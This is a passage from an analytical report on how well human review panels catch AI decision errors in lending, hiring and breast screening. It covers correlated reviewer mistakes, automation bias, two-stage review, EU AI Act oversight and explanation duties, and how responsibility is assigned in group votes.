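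Most of the loss was among the difficult cases. Arbitration reduced the AI procedure's detection rate only from 99% to 92% for cancers that had originally been detected, but from 32% to 9% for cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening. The AI had flagged signs in many of these women that radiologists had missed, and most of that advantage disappeared when people reviewed the flags.

The bank could use the same two steps. Any objection would send a file to a second review, so the bank would review 326 of the 1,000 rejections in the example again, 82 of them wrongful and 244 sound. If the second review removed 74% of the mistaken objections, as the arbitrators did with the AI's false flags, the bank would overturn 64 sound rejections instead of 244. If the wrongful rejections were as easy to recognise as the originally detected cancers, it would still overturn about 76 of the 82.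 It would then make 88 wrong decisions, almost as few as under the majority rule, while helping nearly twice as many wrongly rejected applicants.

If the wrongful rejections were as hard to recognise as the cancers that appeared between screenings, the bank would overturn only about 22 of them, fewer than a single reviewer catches, after far more work. The value of a second look therefore depends on whether reviewers can recognise an error once a colleague points it out. A misread German grade is easy to recognise once someone explains the scale, but an error is hard to recognise when the colleague has only a vague feeling that the score looks too low.

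In a smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. These second readers could see what the first reader had marked. They found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed and corrected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms. Overall, they corrected 48% of the first readers' errors and wrongly changed about 5% of correct readings. These figures combine AI and human first readers, but they are close to those of the video study, where the catch rate was also below one half.

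The kind of error mattered here too. The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. If three such readers voted independently, a majority would correct about 69% of the false alarms about calcium deposits and 11% of those about lumps.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were more willing to correct an AI than a colleague. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after an equally wrong human one. Second readers also made more corrections when they were told whether the first reading came from the AI or a human. Final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms than the second readers removed. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct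 flags, all from the AI. The images included far more cancers than normal screening does, which may have made the readers unusually alert.

Larger trials suggest that a second person is often unnecessary if the AI is good enough. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software sorted the images by risk, and radiologists read low-risk images once and gave the others extra scrutiny (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). About 90% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

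In a mammography trial, screening with AI did at least as well as double reading without it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

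MASAI is strong evidence that one person with a good AI can match two people without one. It is much weaker evidence of how well people catch the AI's errors, because it measured their combined performance. PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, has the same limitation. It found that screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, with about the same number of recalls. Sorting cases by risk also gives the AI's most dangerous mistakes the least human attention, because only one radiologist sees a cancer that the software mistakes for a low-risk image. A bank would create the same problem if it assigned only one reviewer to the rejections its system was most confident about.

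Britain has begun an even larger trial, called EDITH. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that recruitment began on 23 November 2026 and that at least one radiologist will still review every mammogram. In one group the AI will grade the images before the specialists see them, and in another it will examine them afterwards. If the researchers record how often specialists in each group reject the AI's mistakes, they could show how much seeing the AI's opinion first affects that rate.

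## Whether the reviewers' judgments are independent

The catch rates calculated for the bank's panel assume that when one loan officer misses a wrongful rejection, the other two are no more likely to miss it. This is rarely true of colleagues, who read the same file on the same screen after the same training, and who each know that two other people are checking it. If they tend to miss the same errors, their three votes carry less information than three independent votes would, and the bank may overestimate how many wrongful rejections its panel catches.

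### How reviewers come to share mistakes

The AI's output is the most obvious common influence. If all three officers see a low score before they open the file, it pulls them in the same direction, even if they never speak to one another. People are also bad at allowing for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. A loan officer who notices in the file that an applicant has moved house four times could make the same mistake, treating the moves as a further reason to reject her when the AI has already lowered her score for them.

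Reviewers can also make the same mistakes for reasons other than having seen the AI's output. If a payslip is missing from the file, every reviewer lacks the same information. Two of Jana's colleagues misread a German grade because neither had learned the scale. Some cases are hard for both people and AI, which may be why tie-breakers in the hybrid confirmation tree so often repeated the AI's mistakes without having seen its answer. Berger and colleagues also cite research in which people who used large language models came up with less varied ideas. Three recruiters who each ask the same chatbot to summarise a CV may all miss the same detail because the chatbot left it out.

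When reviewers see their colleagues' verdicts, mistakes spread from one reviewer to the next, which is the main weakness of a second-reader procedure. Even if reviewers never see each other's votes, they may rely on one another to do the checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. It lowers the share of errors each reviewer catches, regardless of how it affects the overlap between their mistakes.

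### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose five loan officers each estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, and the bank averages the estimates. If their errors are unrelated, many of them cancel out, and the variance of the average (a standard measure of random error) is one fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If their errors are correlated, fewer cancel out. With n reviewers and an average correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where v is the variance of one reviewer's estimate. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

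m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers count as five independent reviewers if the correlation r is 0, as about 1.7 if r is 0.5, and as one if r is 1. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so when r is 0.5, even 100 reviewers count as slightly less than two.

The formula suits averages better than votes, and it covers only random error. If all five officers overrate the importance of a steady address, averaging their judgments won't remove that bias. The correlation also has to be calculated from the reviewers' mistakes, not their verdicts, because three excellent reviewers would agree on nearly every file simply by being right.

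### When everyone defers to the AI

Votes need a different model. Suppose that on 30% of the system's wrongful rejections, the output is so convincing that every officer accepts it. On the other 70%, each officer catches the mistake 60% of the time, independently of the other officers. A single officer then catches 42% of all wrongful rejections (0.7 × 0.6).

A bank that measured this rate and assumed independence would expect a panel of three to catch 80% if any objection is enough (1 − 0.58³). The panel really catches 66%, or 0.7 × (1 − 0.4³). The other rules change too:

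| | Expected if misses are independent | Actual, with shared deference |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 42% | 42% |
| Any objection | 80% | 66% |
| Majority of three | 38% | 45% |
| All three object | 7% | 15% |

Out of 100 wrongful rejections, the whole panel defers on 30, and all three officers happen to miss another four or five. Adding officers helps only with those four or five. Five officers would catch 69%, and no number of officers could catch more than 70%. It would help more to reduce the shared deference. If a better screen cut the share of errors on which the whole panel defers from 30% to 20%, three officers would catch 75%.

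The majority rule does better here than the bank would have expected. Because the officers tend to defer on the same files, their misses are concentrated there. On the remaining files each officer is right 60% of the time, which is often enough for a majority vote to help. Overlapping misses do the most harm to a rule that relies on at least one officer catching what the others miss. Still, the majority catches only about three more errors in every 100 than one officer would, and it takes three times the work.

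In this example the correlation between any two officers' catches is about 0.31, so by the first formula the three are equivalent to roughly 1.9 independent officers. The 70% ceiling can't be inferred from that figure, because a panel whose members all find some files a little harder than others could have the same correlation and still improve with every new member.

Sometimes every reviewer misses the same error, as when all 12 experts in the study of teaching videos accepted a mistake about DNA. We don't know how common such errors are in lending or recruitment, and a bank can't tell from its reviewers' individual catch rate, which would be 42% in both columns of the table.

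### What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether experts correct a mistake less readily when they think an AI made it. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI had. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where the student had four answers right and deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student had one right and deserved a 2. Each teacher graded one version.

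When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

Wrongful loan rejections and misread German grades are both harsh errors, so the pull is in the direction that matters most for these panels. General scepticism did not protect the teachers, who on average were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A company that chose three young, highly qualified, tech-minded recruiters to oversee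 its system might end up with three people who share the same weakness.

The experiment shows a common influence on individual teachers, but it doesn't measure how often three teachers would fail on the same exercise. The AI label also accounted for only part of the error. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade still ended up 1.4 points from the correct one, almost half the original three-point error, although the right and wrong answers were on the page. Every teacher saw a suggestion, so we don't know how well they would have graded without one, but the result gives some reason to hide colleagues' verdicts as well as the AI's.

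In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied how several reviewers judged the same AI-generated video advertisements. Staff at their company, which generates the ads, reviewed 120 of them scene by scene. Other AI models had already flagged possible faults, such as a garbled product label. Each reviewer accepted or rejected the flags and added problems of their own, without seeing anyone else's votes. Two reviewers later went through 60 of the same ads with the flags hidden.

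A majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the flags were on screen. The two reviewers who worked without the flags did so in 26% of scenes on average. One of these two had reviewed the same ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the flags and 19% without.

The flags also seem to have made reviewers agree more. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. On whether the product was wrong, kappa was 0.61 among reviewers who saw the flags and 0.17 between the two who worked without them. Reviewers could not see each other's votes, so the shared screen is the most likely reason for the difference.

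In scenes that more than one person reviewed, reviewers found 29 product problems that the AI had not flagged, and 26 of these were marked by only one reviewer. The same was true of only 30 of the 260 problems that the AI had flagged. A majority rule would therefore have discarded nearly all the problems that people noticed and the AI missed.

The flags may have pointed to real faults that people overlook on their own, so more agreement does not necessarily mean more shared error. There is some sign that reviewers trusted the AI too much. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product in the main round, but in a separate test, where people labelled 120 scenes without seeing the AI's findings, only 26 of its 56 flags were right. However, the main round probably contained more faulty scenes, and nobody labelled those scenes independently, so the study doesn't show how many of the extra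 marks were mistakes. The two kappa scores also come from different people and partly different ads. If the scores are treated as correlations, three reviewers are worth about 2.2 independent reviewers without the flags and 1.4 with them, but this overstates the overlap in their errors because reviewers also agree when they are right.

### Whether a second person checks the machine

Researchers studying cockpit automation asked the same question long before the AI Act. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. A monitoring aid prompted them to respond to gauges and points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

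On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure, nor did adding the word "verify" to each of the aid's messages or telling students that they must check every one. Students trained about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. The experiment appears to be the one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

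Upholding a wrongful rejection is like following a wrong instruction, so the training result is mildly encouraging for Article 14(4)(b), which calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The result for pairs is less encouraging, though these pairs were not a voting panel. The pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot was supposed to help watch the screen but was also working through multiplication problems, and so did not amount to a second check.

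Later experiments measured how much people check when they share the job. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant control room, where one task was to cross-check a highly reliable automatic process. People with a partner checked less than people working alone, and the two partners' combined checks did not significantly exceed one person's. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the task were also more likely to miss unexpected failures.

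Both that study and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that individual feedback helps. In the 2018 experiments, people who worked in pairs and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures, and the pair did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, the pair did better than one person.

A drop of that size would make the bank's panel much less effective. Suppose each officer catches 42% of wrongful rejections when working alone, but a quarter fewer, about 32%, when they know that two colleagues have the same file. Even if their misses remain independent, the panel's catch rate falls from 80% to 68% if any objection is enough. Under the majority rule, it falls from 38% to 24%, little more than half of the 42% that one officer would catch alone.

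The evidence is limited. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that there are very few experiments on loafing among people who check the same thing, and that most of these study two people working at the same time rather than one after the other. Students and volunteers in a simulation also have less at stake than a loan officer.

A single reviewer may also have this problem, because people can rely on a machine as they would on a colleague. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which people who worked with a robot looked for defects less attentively than people who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. For the bank, the relevant comparison is therefore between three reviewers who may rely on the system and each other, and one who may rely on the system.

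### Keeping the judgments apart

The easiest precaution is to have every reviewer record a verdict and a reason before any discussion. In the example with shared deference, at least one officer spots 66 of every 100 wrongful rejections, but a majority spots only 45. Discussion could help the group catch the other 20 or so, if the one officer who noticed the error can persuade a colleague. It could also make the group miss some of the 45, if a confident officer talks the others out of their doubts. It is unlikely to help with the 30 on which everyone deferred, because nobody has a doubt to raise. With a record of the first verdicts, the bank can see whether discussion corrects more errors than it introduces.

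Hiding colleagues' verdicts until everyone has voted prevents copying, but the reviewers in Agarwaal and colleagues' study could not see each other's votes and still agreed closely when they saw the same flags. Hiding votes also does not address loafing, since each officer knows that others are reading the file. The monitoring experiments suggest that a better way to address loafing is to tell officers in advance that the bank will score each of them individually, for instance on seeded errors.

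Varied expertise reduces the overlap in what misleads reviewers. Suppose one of the three officers used to manage short-term rentals and is not fooled by half of the errors that fool the other two. The officer catches 60% of those errors, the same rate as on other files. If one objection is enough to stop a decision, the panel's catch rate rises from 66% to 75%. Under the majority rule it stays at 45%, because the other two officers outvote the third. A bank that recruits people with different backgrounds and then decides by majority vote loses most of the benefit of their expertise.

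The reviewers also have to miss different things, which different job titles don't guarantee. A lawyer and a recruiter may know equally little about German grades. A reviewer who is bad at the task differs from the others in an unhelpful way, as happened with the hybrid confirmation tree when its tie-breaker came from the weakest third of performers.

### Hiding the AI's output

If the AI's output strongly influences all the reviewers, the obvious remedy is to hide it until they have reached their own judgments. Berger and colleagues favour keeping human judgment free of the AI's influence, partly because people who rely on a system may lose the ability to judge without it. But in their data, doing so improved results by only about five percentage points on the cases the AI got wrong, presumably because hard cases remain hard without the AI.

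There is also evidence for showing reviewers the AI's output. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants classify statements as true or false. When participants had to decide every case, they were more accurate if they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They tried less hard when the estimate was confident, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the information. But this result is about accuracy over all statements, not how many of the AI's errors participants caught.

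Reviewers who work without flags may also tire sooner. In the advertising study, one person reviewed the ads both with and without flags. Without them, this person marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes over the first 20 ads, then in 21% and 12% of scenes in later ads. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the flags on screen, the same person's marks held fairly steady on the same ads. The other reviewer who worked without flags also sped up but kept marking about as many scenes, so the drop in marks may be one person's habit. A company that hides the output should at least keep review sessions short.

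Hiding the system's output from reviewers raises a more basic legal problem. Article 14(4) calls for overseers who can interpret the output, notice when the system behaves oddly, and decide to disregard or reverse the output. Someone who never sees the output can't do any of this. If Jana's company had hidden the scores, she would have rated the German applicant highly, but she would not have discovered that the system misreads German diplomas. She suspected it because she saw a poor score next to an excellent grade.

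The company could reply that its blind reviewers only supply independent opinions, and that the overseer is someone else, who compares those opinions with the system's output, looks into the differences and decides. The wording of the Act seems to allow this. But the votes then serve only as evidence, and the company complies only if the overseer has the training, authority and time that the Act requires.

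The Act does not oblige a provider to hide the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14(4)(b) requires providers only to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. They question whether that is enough, and whether the duty falls on the right party, since the bias also depends on people's motivation and on how the deployer organises their work. They suggest that the harmonised standards, the technical specifications meant to help companies comply with the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Until the standards do, a provider could argue that a warning on the screen satisfies point (b). Skitka's students ignored the word "verify", which suggests that such a warning might achieve little.

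### Judging the case twice

A two-stage procedure could meet both demands. Each officer first reads the file without seeing the system's output or anyone else's view, and records a verdict with reasons. The software locks that verdict, then shows the system's score and the main factors behind it. The officer compares the score with the first verdict, gives a final verdict and explains any change. This way, every officer can interpret the output and reject it before the bank acts on it.

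In the second stage, the AI can influence reviewers again. In Berger and colleagues' data, one in five people who had the right answer gave it up after seeing wrong AI advice. Careful checking may not prevent this. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read an AI's answer and researched it online. The research left them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They were not experts in these subjects, so a loan officer may hold more firmly to their own view of a loan.

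The share of errors caught therefore depends on whether the bank counts the officers' first verdicts or their final ones. Suppose each of three officers, working blind, catches 60% of wrongful rejections, and a fifth of those who were right change their minds after seeing the score. Each officer's final catch rate is then 48%. If their misses are independent, a majority of the first verdicts catches 65% of the errors, but a majority of the final verdicts catches only 47%. If one objection is enough, the first verdicts catch 94% and the final verdicts 86%.

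Counting only the first verdicts would go too far. An officer may have overlooked a debt mentioned in the system's explanation, and lending to that applicant could do real harm. If the second verdicts never affected the result, interpreting the output would also become a formality, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14(4). The bank could instead send any file that receives an objection at the first stage to a discussion in which the officers see everything. To withdraw an objection, an officer would have to point to something in the file, and the score alone would not be enough.

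Officers who know that the score will appear in a minute may still enter a quick guess and wait for it. Grading officers on their first verdicts would discourage this. The bank could also withhold the score until the officer has written a reason that refers to the file.

Two-stage review is harder to arrange for some systems. A security officer can't check a biometric match without seeing the face the system picked, but the football club could first show the footage beside several similar photographs without revealing which one the system chose. An officer who picks a different man, or none of them, has given an answer the system did not suggest. If an alarm requires action within seconds, reviewers have no time to judge the case before seeing the system's answer. There is also no single case to judge in advance when an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps.

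The provider is best placed to build the two stages, because it controls what appears on the screen and when. A bank that hides the score on its own risks departing from the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires it to follow. If the instructions leave the order open, Article 26(3) probably lets the bank have its officers read the file before they see the score. The bank should settle this with the provider before buying the system, since software that shows the score at the top of every file makes an independent first verdict almost impossible.

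## Who answers for a group's decision

Suppose the bank's panel upholds a rejection by two votes to one, and it later discovers that the system had counted a stranger's debt against the applicant. She may ask who is legally responsible, why the bank turned her down, and who could have prevented the mistake. The bank is responsible and has to explain the decision. But the panel members may have no shared reasons to give her, and perhaps no single reviewer could have stopped the rejection.

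### Legal responsibility stays with the bank

The bank must assign oversight to suitable people, but Article 26 still places the deployer's duties on the bank itself, however many people vote. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, places final responsibility for an AI system's actions on people at the provider and at the organisation using the system. The guide is not binding, and it is unclear about whether these people are managers or the staff who review outputs.

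Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, covers infringements by "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers but not a loan officer who reviews files for the bank. A deployer that breaches Article 26, or a provider whose system does not meet Article 14, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a lender with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

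Under Article 26, the authority would look at whether the bank gave its reviewers the competence, training, authority and support they needed. A wrongful rejection is not in itself a breach, and one bad vote might not lead to a fine if the bank had done this. If it hadn't, the authority could fine it even if the panel happened to decide every case correctly. The authority would also consider how many people the breach affected, whether the bank was negligent, and how responsible it was given the technical and organisational measures it took. Blaming two careless reviewers out of three would be a weak defence, because the bank chose the reviewers and the voting rule.

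Reviewers may still face consequences under other laws. For example, the Act does not prevent the bank from disciplining an officer who approved files without reading them.

Lenders that use credit-scoring systems also have to describe their oversight in advance. Under Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the authority of the results. The assessment covers how the lender will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. A lender that relied on a panel would have to describe it in the assessment, and would then find it hard to dismiss the panel as an informal arrangement among staff.

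### What the logs must show

The Act does not generally require a record of how each reviewer voted. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use.

The logging requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification. The logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who took part in verifying the result. If three security officers at the football club check a match and one refuses to confirm it, the log should arguably name all three, since the one who refused also took part. But Article 12 does not explicitly require the log to record that officer's disagreement or the reason for it.

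A bank's system might log only the score and the final decision. If the officers vote by email or in separate software, their votes may not be part of the system's automatic logs, so the duty to keep those logs for at least six months might not cover them. If an applicant complained after eight months, the bank might no longer have a record of who voted to reject her. The bank would be wise to keep the votes for as long as applicants can challenge its decisions.

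A recorded dissent can also affect the deployer's duty to monitor the system. If Jana writes in an applicant's file that the recruitment system misreads German diplomas, and her two colleagues outvote her, the company may still have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Article 26(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, would then oblige it to suspend the system and report the problem. The vote settled only that one application, so the company could hardly use it to claim that Jana's warning gave it no such reason.

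### What the applicant can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical-infrastructure systems, and other laws can restrict it.

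This right may already apply. The European Parliament and Council postponed the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, and the transitional rule for systems already on the market refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore have an uncertain case.

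Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, this may limit the article's practical effect, because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover decisions over which a panel has real influence. In that case, Article 86 could matter most to people whose cases received genuine human review.

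The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The Act's €15 million limit on fines does not cover a failure to explain, so the penalty would generally depend on national rules.

### When a vote has no coherent reasons

Suppose the system refuses a loan, and the refusal is right only if the income data are accurate and the applicant's debt ratio exceeds the bank's limit. Three reviewers check both points:

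| | Are the income data accurate? | Does the debt ratio exceed the limit? | Should the refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel overturns the refusal by two votes to one, although a majority accepts each of the grounds for it. The panel's majority votes are therefore inconsistent with one another, even though each reviewer votes consistently.

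The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern in a three-judge court, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. In their example, a defendant is liable only if a contract prohibited an act and the defendant did it. A majority of the judges accepts each point, but only one judge accepts both. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit later pointed out that any group judging several connected questions can face the same problem.

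In the loan example the applicant gets the loan, so she is unlikely to ask for an explanation. The problem is more serious when a panel upholds a refusal. Suppose the bank may refuse a loan if the applicant's income is too low or her debts are too high. Reviewer A thinks her income is too low but her debts are acceptable, B thinks her debts are too high but her income is acceptable, and C thinks both are acceptable. The panel upholds the refusal by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

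If the applicant asks for the main elements of the decision, the bank can't name a ground that the panel accepted. If it tells her that her income was too low, it gives a reason that two of the three reviewers rejected. She might then send in new payslips and learn that the other vote against her was about her debts. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that misstates why the panel refused the loan would not meet that standard.

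A bank can discover this inconsistency only if its reviewers record their view of each ground, rather than just "uphold" or "overturn".

### Ways to produce coherent reasons

The panel could vote on each ground and let the result follow from those votes. In the first example, the refusal would stand because a majority accepts both grounds. In the second, the panel would overturn it because a majority rejects both. Either way, the bank could explain the result by citing the majority's findings.

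The drawback is clearest in the first example, where the system's refusal stands even though two of the three reviewers think it is wrong. Majority voting already prevents one reviewer from overriding the system alone, and voting on grounds can prevent even two from doing so together. That makes it harder to argue that the reviewers have the power to override an output under Article 14(4)(d).

Voting on grounds also changes the error rates. Suppose that, in the first example, each reviewer judges each ground correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other ground and the other reviewers. If the income data are wrong but the debt ratio is too high, a majority vote on the outcome would overturn the wrongful refusal 93% of the time, compared with 91% for votes on the grounds. If both grounds are true, a vote on the outcome would wrongly overturn the refusal 30% of the time, compared with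 20% for votes on the grounds. Voting on the outcome catches slightly more errors partly because some reviewers miss the bad income data but misjudge the debt ratio, and so overturn the refusal for the wrong reason.

Reviewers can also manipulate a vote on grounds. In the first example, reviewer B accepts the income data but wants to overturn the refusal. If B falsely claimed that the data were wrong, a majority would reject that ground and the refusal would be overturned. Requiring reviewers to cite evidence in the file for each answer would make this harder.

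Another remedy is to have one member write the reasons and take responsibility for them. If the writer only reports the vote, the inconsistency remains. If the writer must find a ground that at least two members will sign, there will be none, and the panel will have to discuss the case again. That takes time and makes the final judgments less independent. If the writer may decide the case and treat the votes as advice, the reasons can be coherent, but the bank has one overseer with two advisers.

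No voting rule avoids these trade-offs entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Dietrich and List about groups that judge connected questions like those in the court case. It sets four conditions:

- the rule works for any consistent opinions the members may hold;
- the group always reaches a complete and consistent set of answers;
- the answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question;
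- the group adopts any answer on which all its members agree.

The only rules that meet all four conditions copy the judgments of one fixed member. Voting on grounds gives up the third condition, because the outcome no longer depends on what the members think of it. The bank could instead give up the second and let the panel leave a case undecided, for instance by sending a file to further review when no ground for refusal has a majority. That seems the most sensible choice for loan refusals, provided the bank has time and doesn't treat the undecided application as rejected.

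A single reviewer does not face this problem. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution for courts, and that this casts doubt on the belief that several judges are wiser than one. That doubt applies only partly to review panels, because a single reviewer's reasons can be consistent with each other and still rely on a debt that belongs to someone else.

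### Who could have prevented the harm

Mohsen and Naumov say a procedure has k-oversight if at least k people are responsible whenever harm occurs. A person is responsible if they could have prevented the harm alone. The paper's main result is that if a procedure can have k-oversight, k people are enough to provide it. Only the people in charge of each step change, while the steps stay the same.

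The proof sorts the points in a procedure into levels according to how close they are to unavoidable harm. At level zero, nobody can prevent the harm any more. The procedure can fall only one level at a time, and at every higher level, at least one choice keeps it from falling. If a different person is in charge of each of k levels, the procedure can't reach the harm unless every one of them lets it fall. Mohsen and Naumov give an efficient algorithm that checks whether k-oversight is possible and, if so, assigns the steps.

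The result implies that three officers on the bank's panel, voting in turn, may each be unable to prevent a wrongful rejection, but two officers can share the same three votes so that either could have prevented it. The first officer casts the first vote and, if that vote is to overturn the rejection, the second vote as well, and the other officer casts the rest. The first officer can overturn the rejection by using both of those votes against it. If the first officer uses either of them to uphold it, the other officer can overturn it with the remaining votes.

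This amounts to letting either officer overturn the rejection, so the bank would do better to adopt that rule openly. The example shows that adding reviewers does not necessarily make more people responsible in this sense.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a related result about responsibility for every outcome, not just harmful ones. A responsibility gap exists when nobody could individually have prevented the outcome. If everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the procedure unfolds, at some point one person can settle the result either way. In the paper's example, a dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member is individually responsible for the majority's decision, but the dean always is,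 because the dean could have decided differently at the start.

The bank's head of lending may be in the dean's position. Naumov and Tao remark that academic administrators often delegate decisions to committees to avoid making unpopular ones themselves. A lending manager who can decide any file personally but sends unpopular cases to a panel could have prevented every wrongful rejection. In practice this probably matters more than the theorem, because the manager also chose the panel's members and voting rule.

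Researchers disagree about whether several people should share responsibility for a decision. Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard, since one unreliable person can't cause the harm alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats it as a problem, and proves that only an elected dictatorship avoids it. If any of three officers can overturn a rejection, all three are responsible for a wrongful one. This protects the applicant if each officer reviews the case properly, but it also lets each officer blame the other two.

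### What this formal sense of responsibility leaves out

The formal definition can clear people whom most of us would blame. Mohsen and Naumov give the example of three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat's life, and all vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so none is responsible under this definition. An alternative is to ask whether each person did the best they could, which here means voting to spare the cat. But that test only makes sense when everyone acts once and at the same time, so it doesn't fit the step-by-step procedures in Mohsen and Naumov's paper.

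The bank's applicant would rightly be dissatisfied if told that nobody was responsible because both officers who voted against her were equally careless. Each officer could have read the file properly, even if changing one vote might not have changed the result.

The basic definition also ignores what people know. Naumov and Tao describe a game in which Alice holds a short and a long straw and Bob picks one without being able to tell them apart. Bob could have prevented the outcome by picking the other straw, but it makes little sense to blame him for not doing so. They therefore suggest that a responsible person must also have known how to prevent the outcome. A loan officer who sees only a score is in a similar position, because the officer may have a working override but no way of knowing when to use it.

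The definition also leaves out effort and motive. An officer who studied a file for twenty minutes and made an honest mistake is as responsible under it as one who upheld the rejection without reading the file. The test is useful for checking whether a voting rule gives anyone the power to prevent harm, but it can't show whether a reviewer deserves blame, and it doesn't affect the bank's legal duties.

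### Whether recorded votes make responsibility clearer

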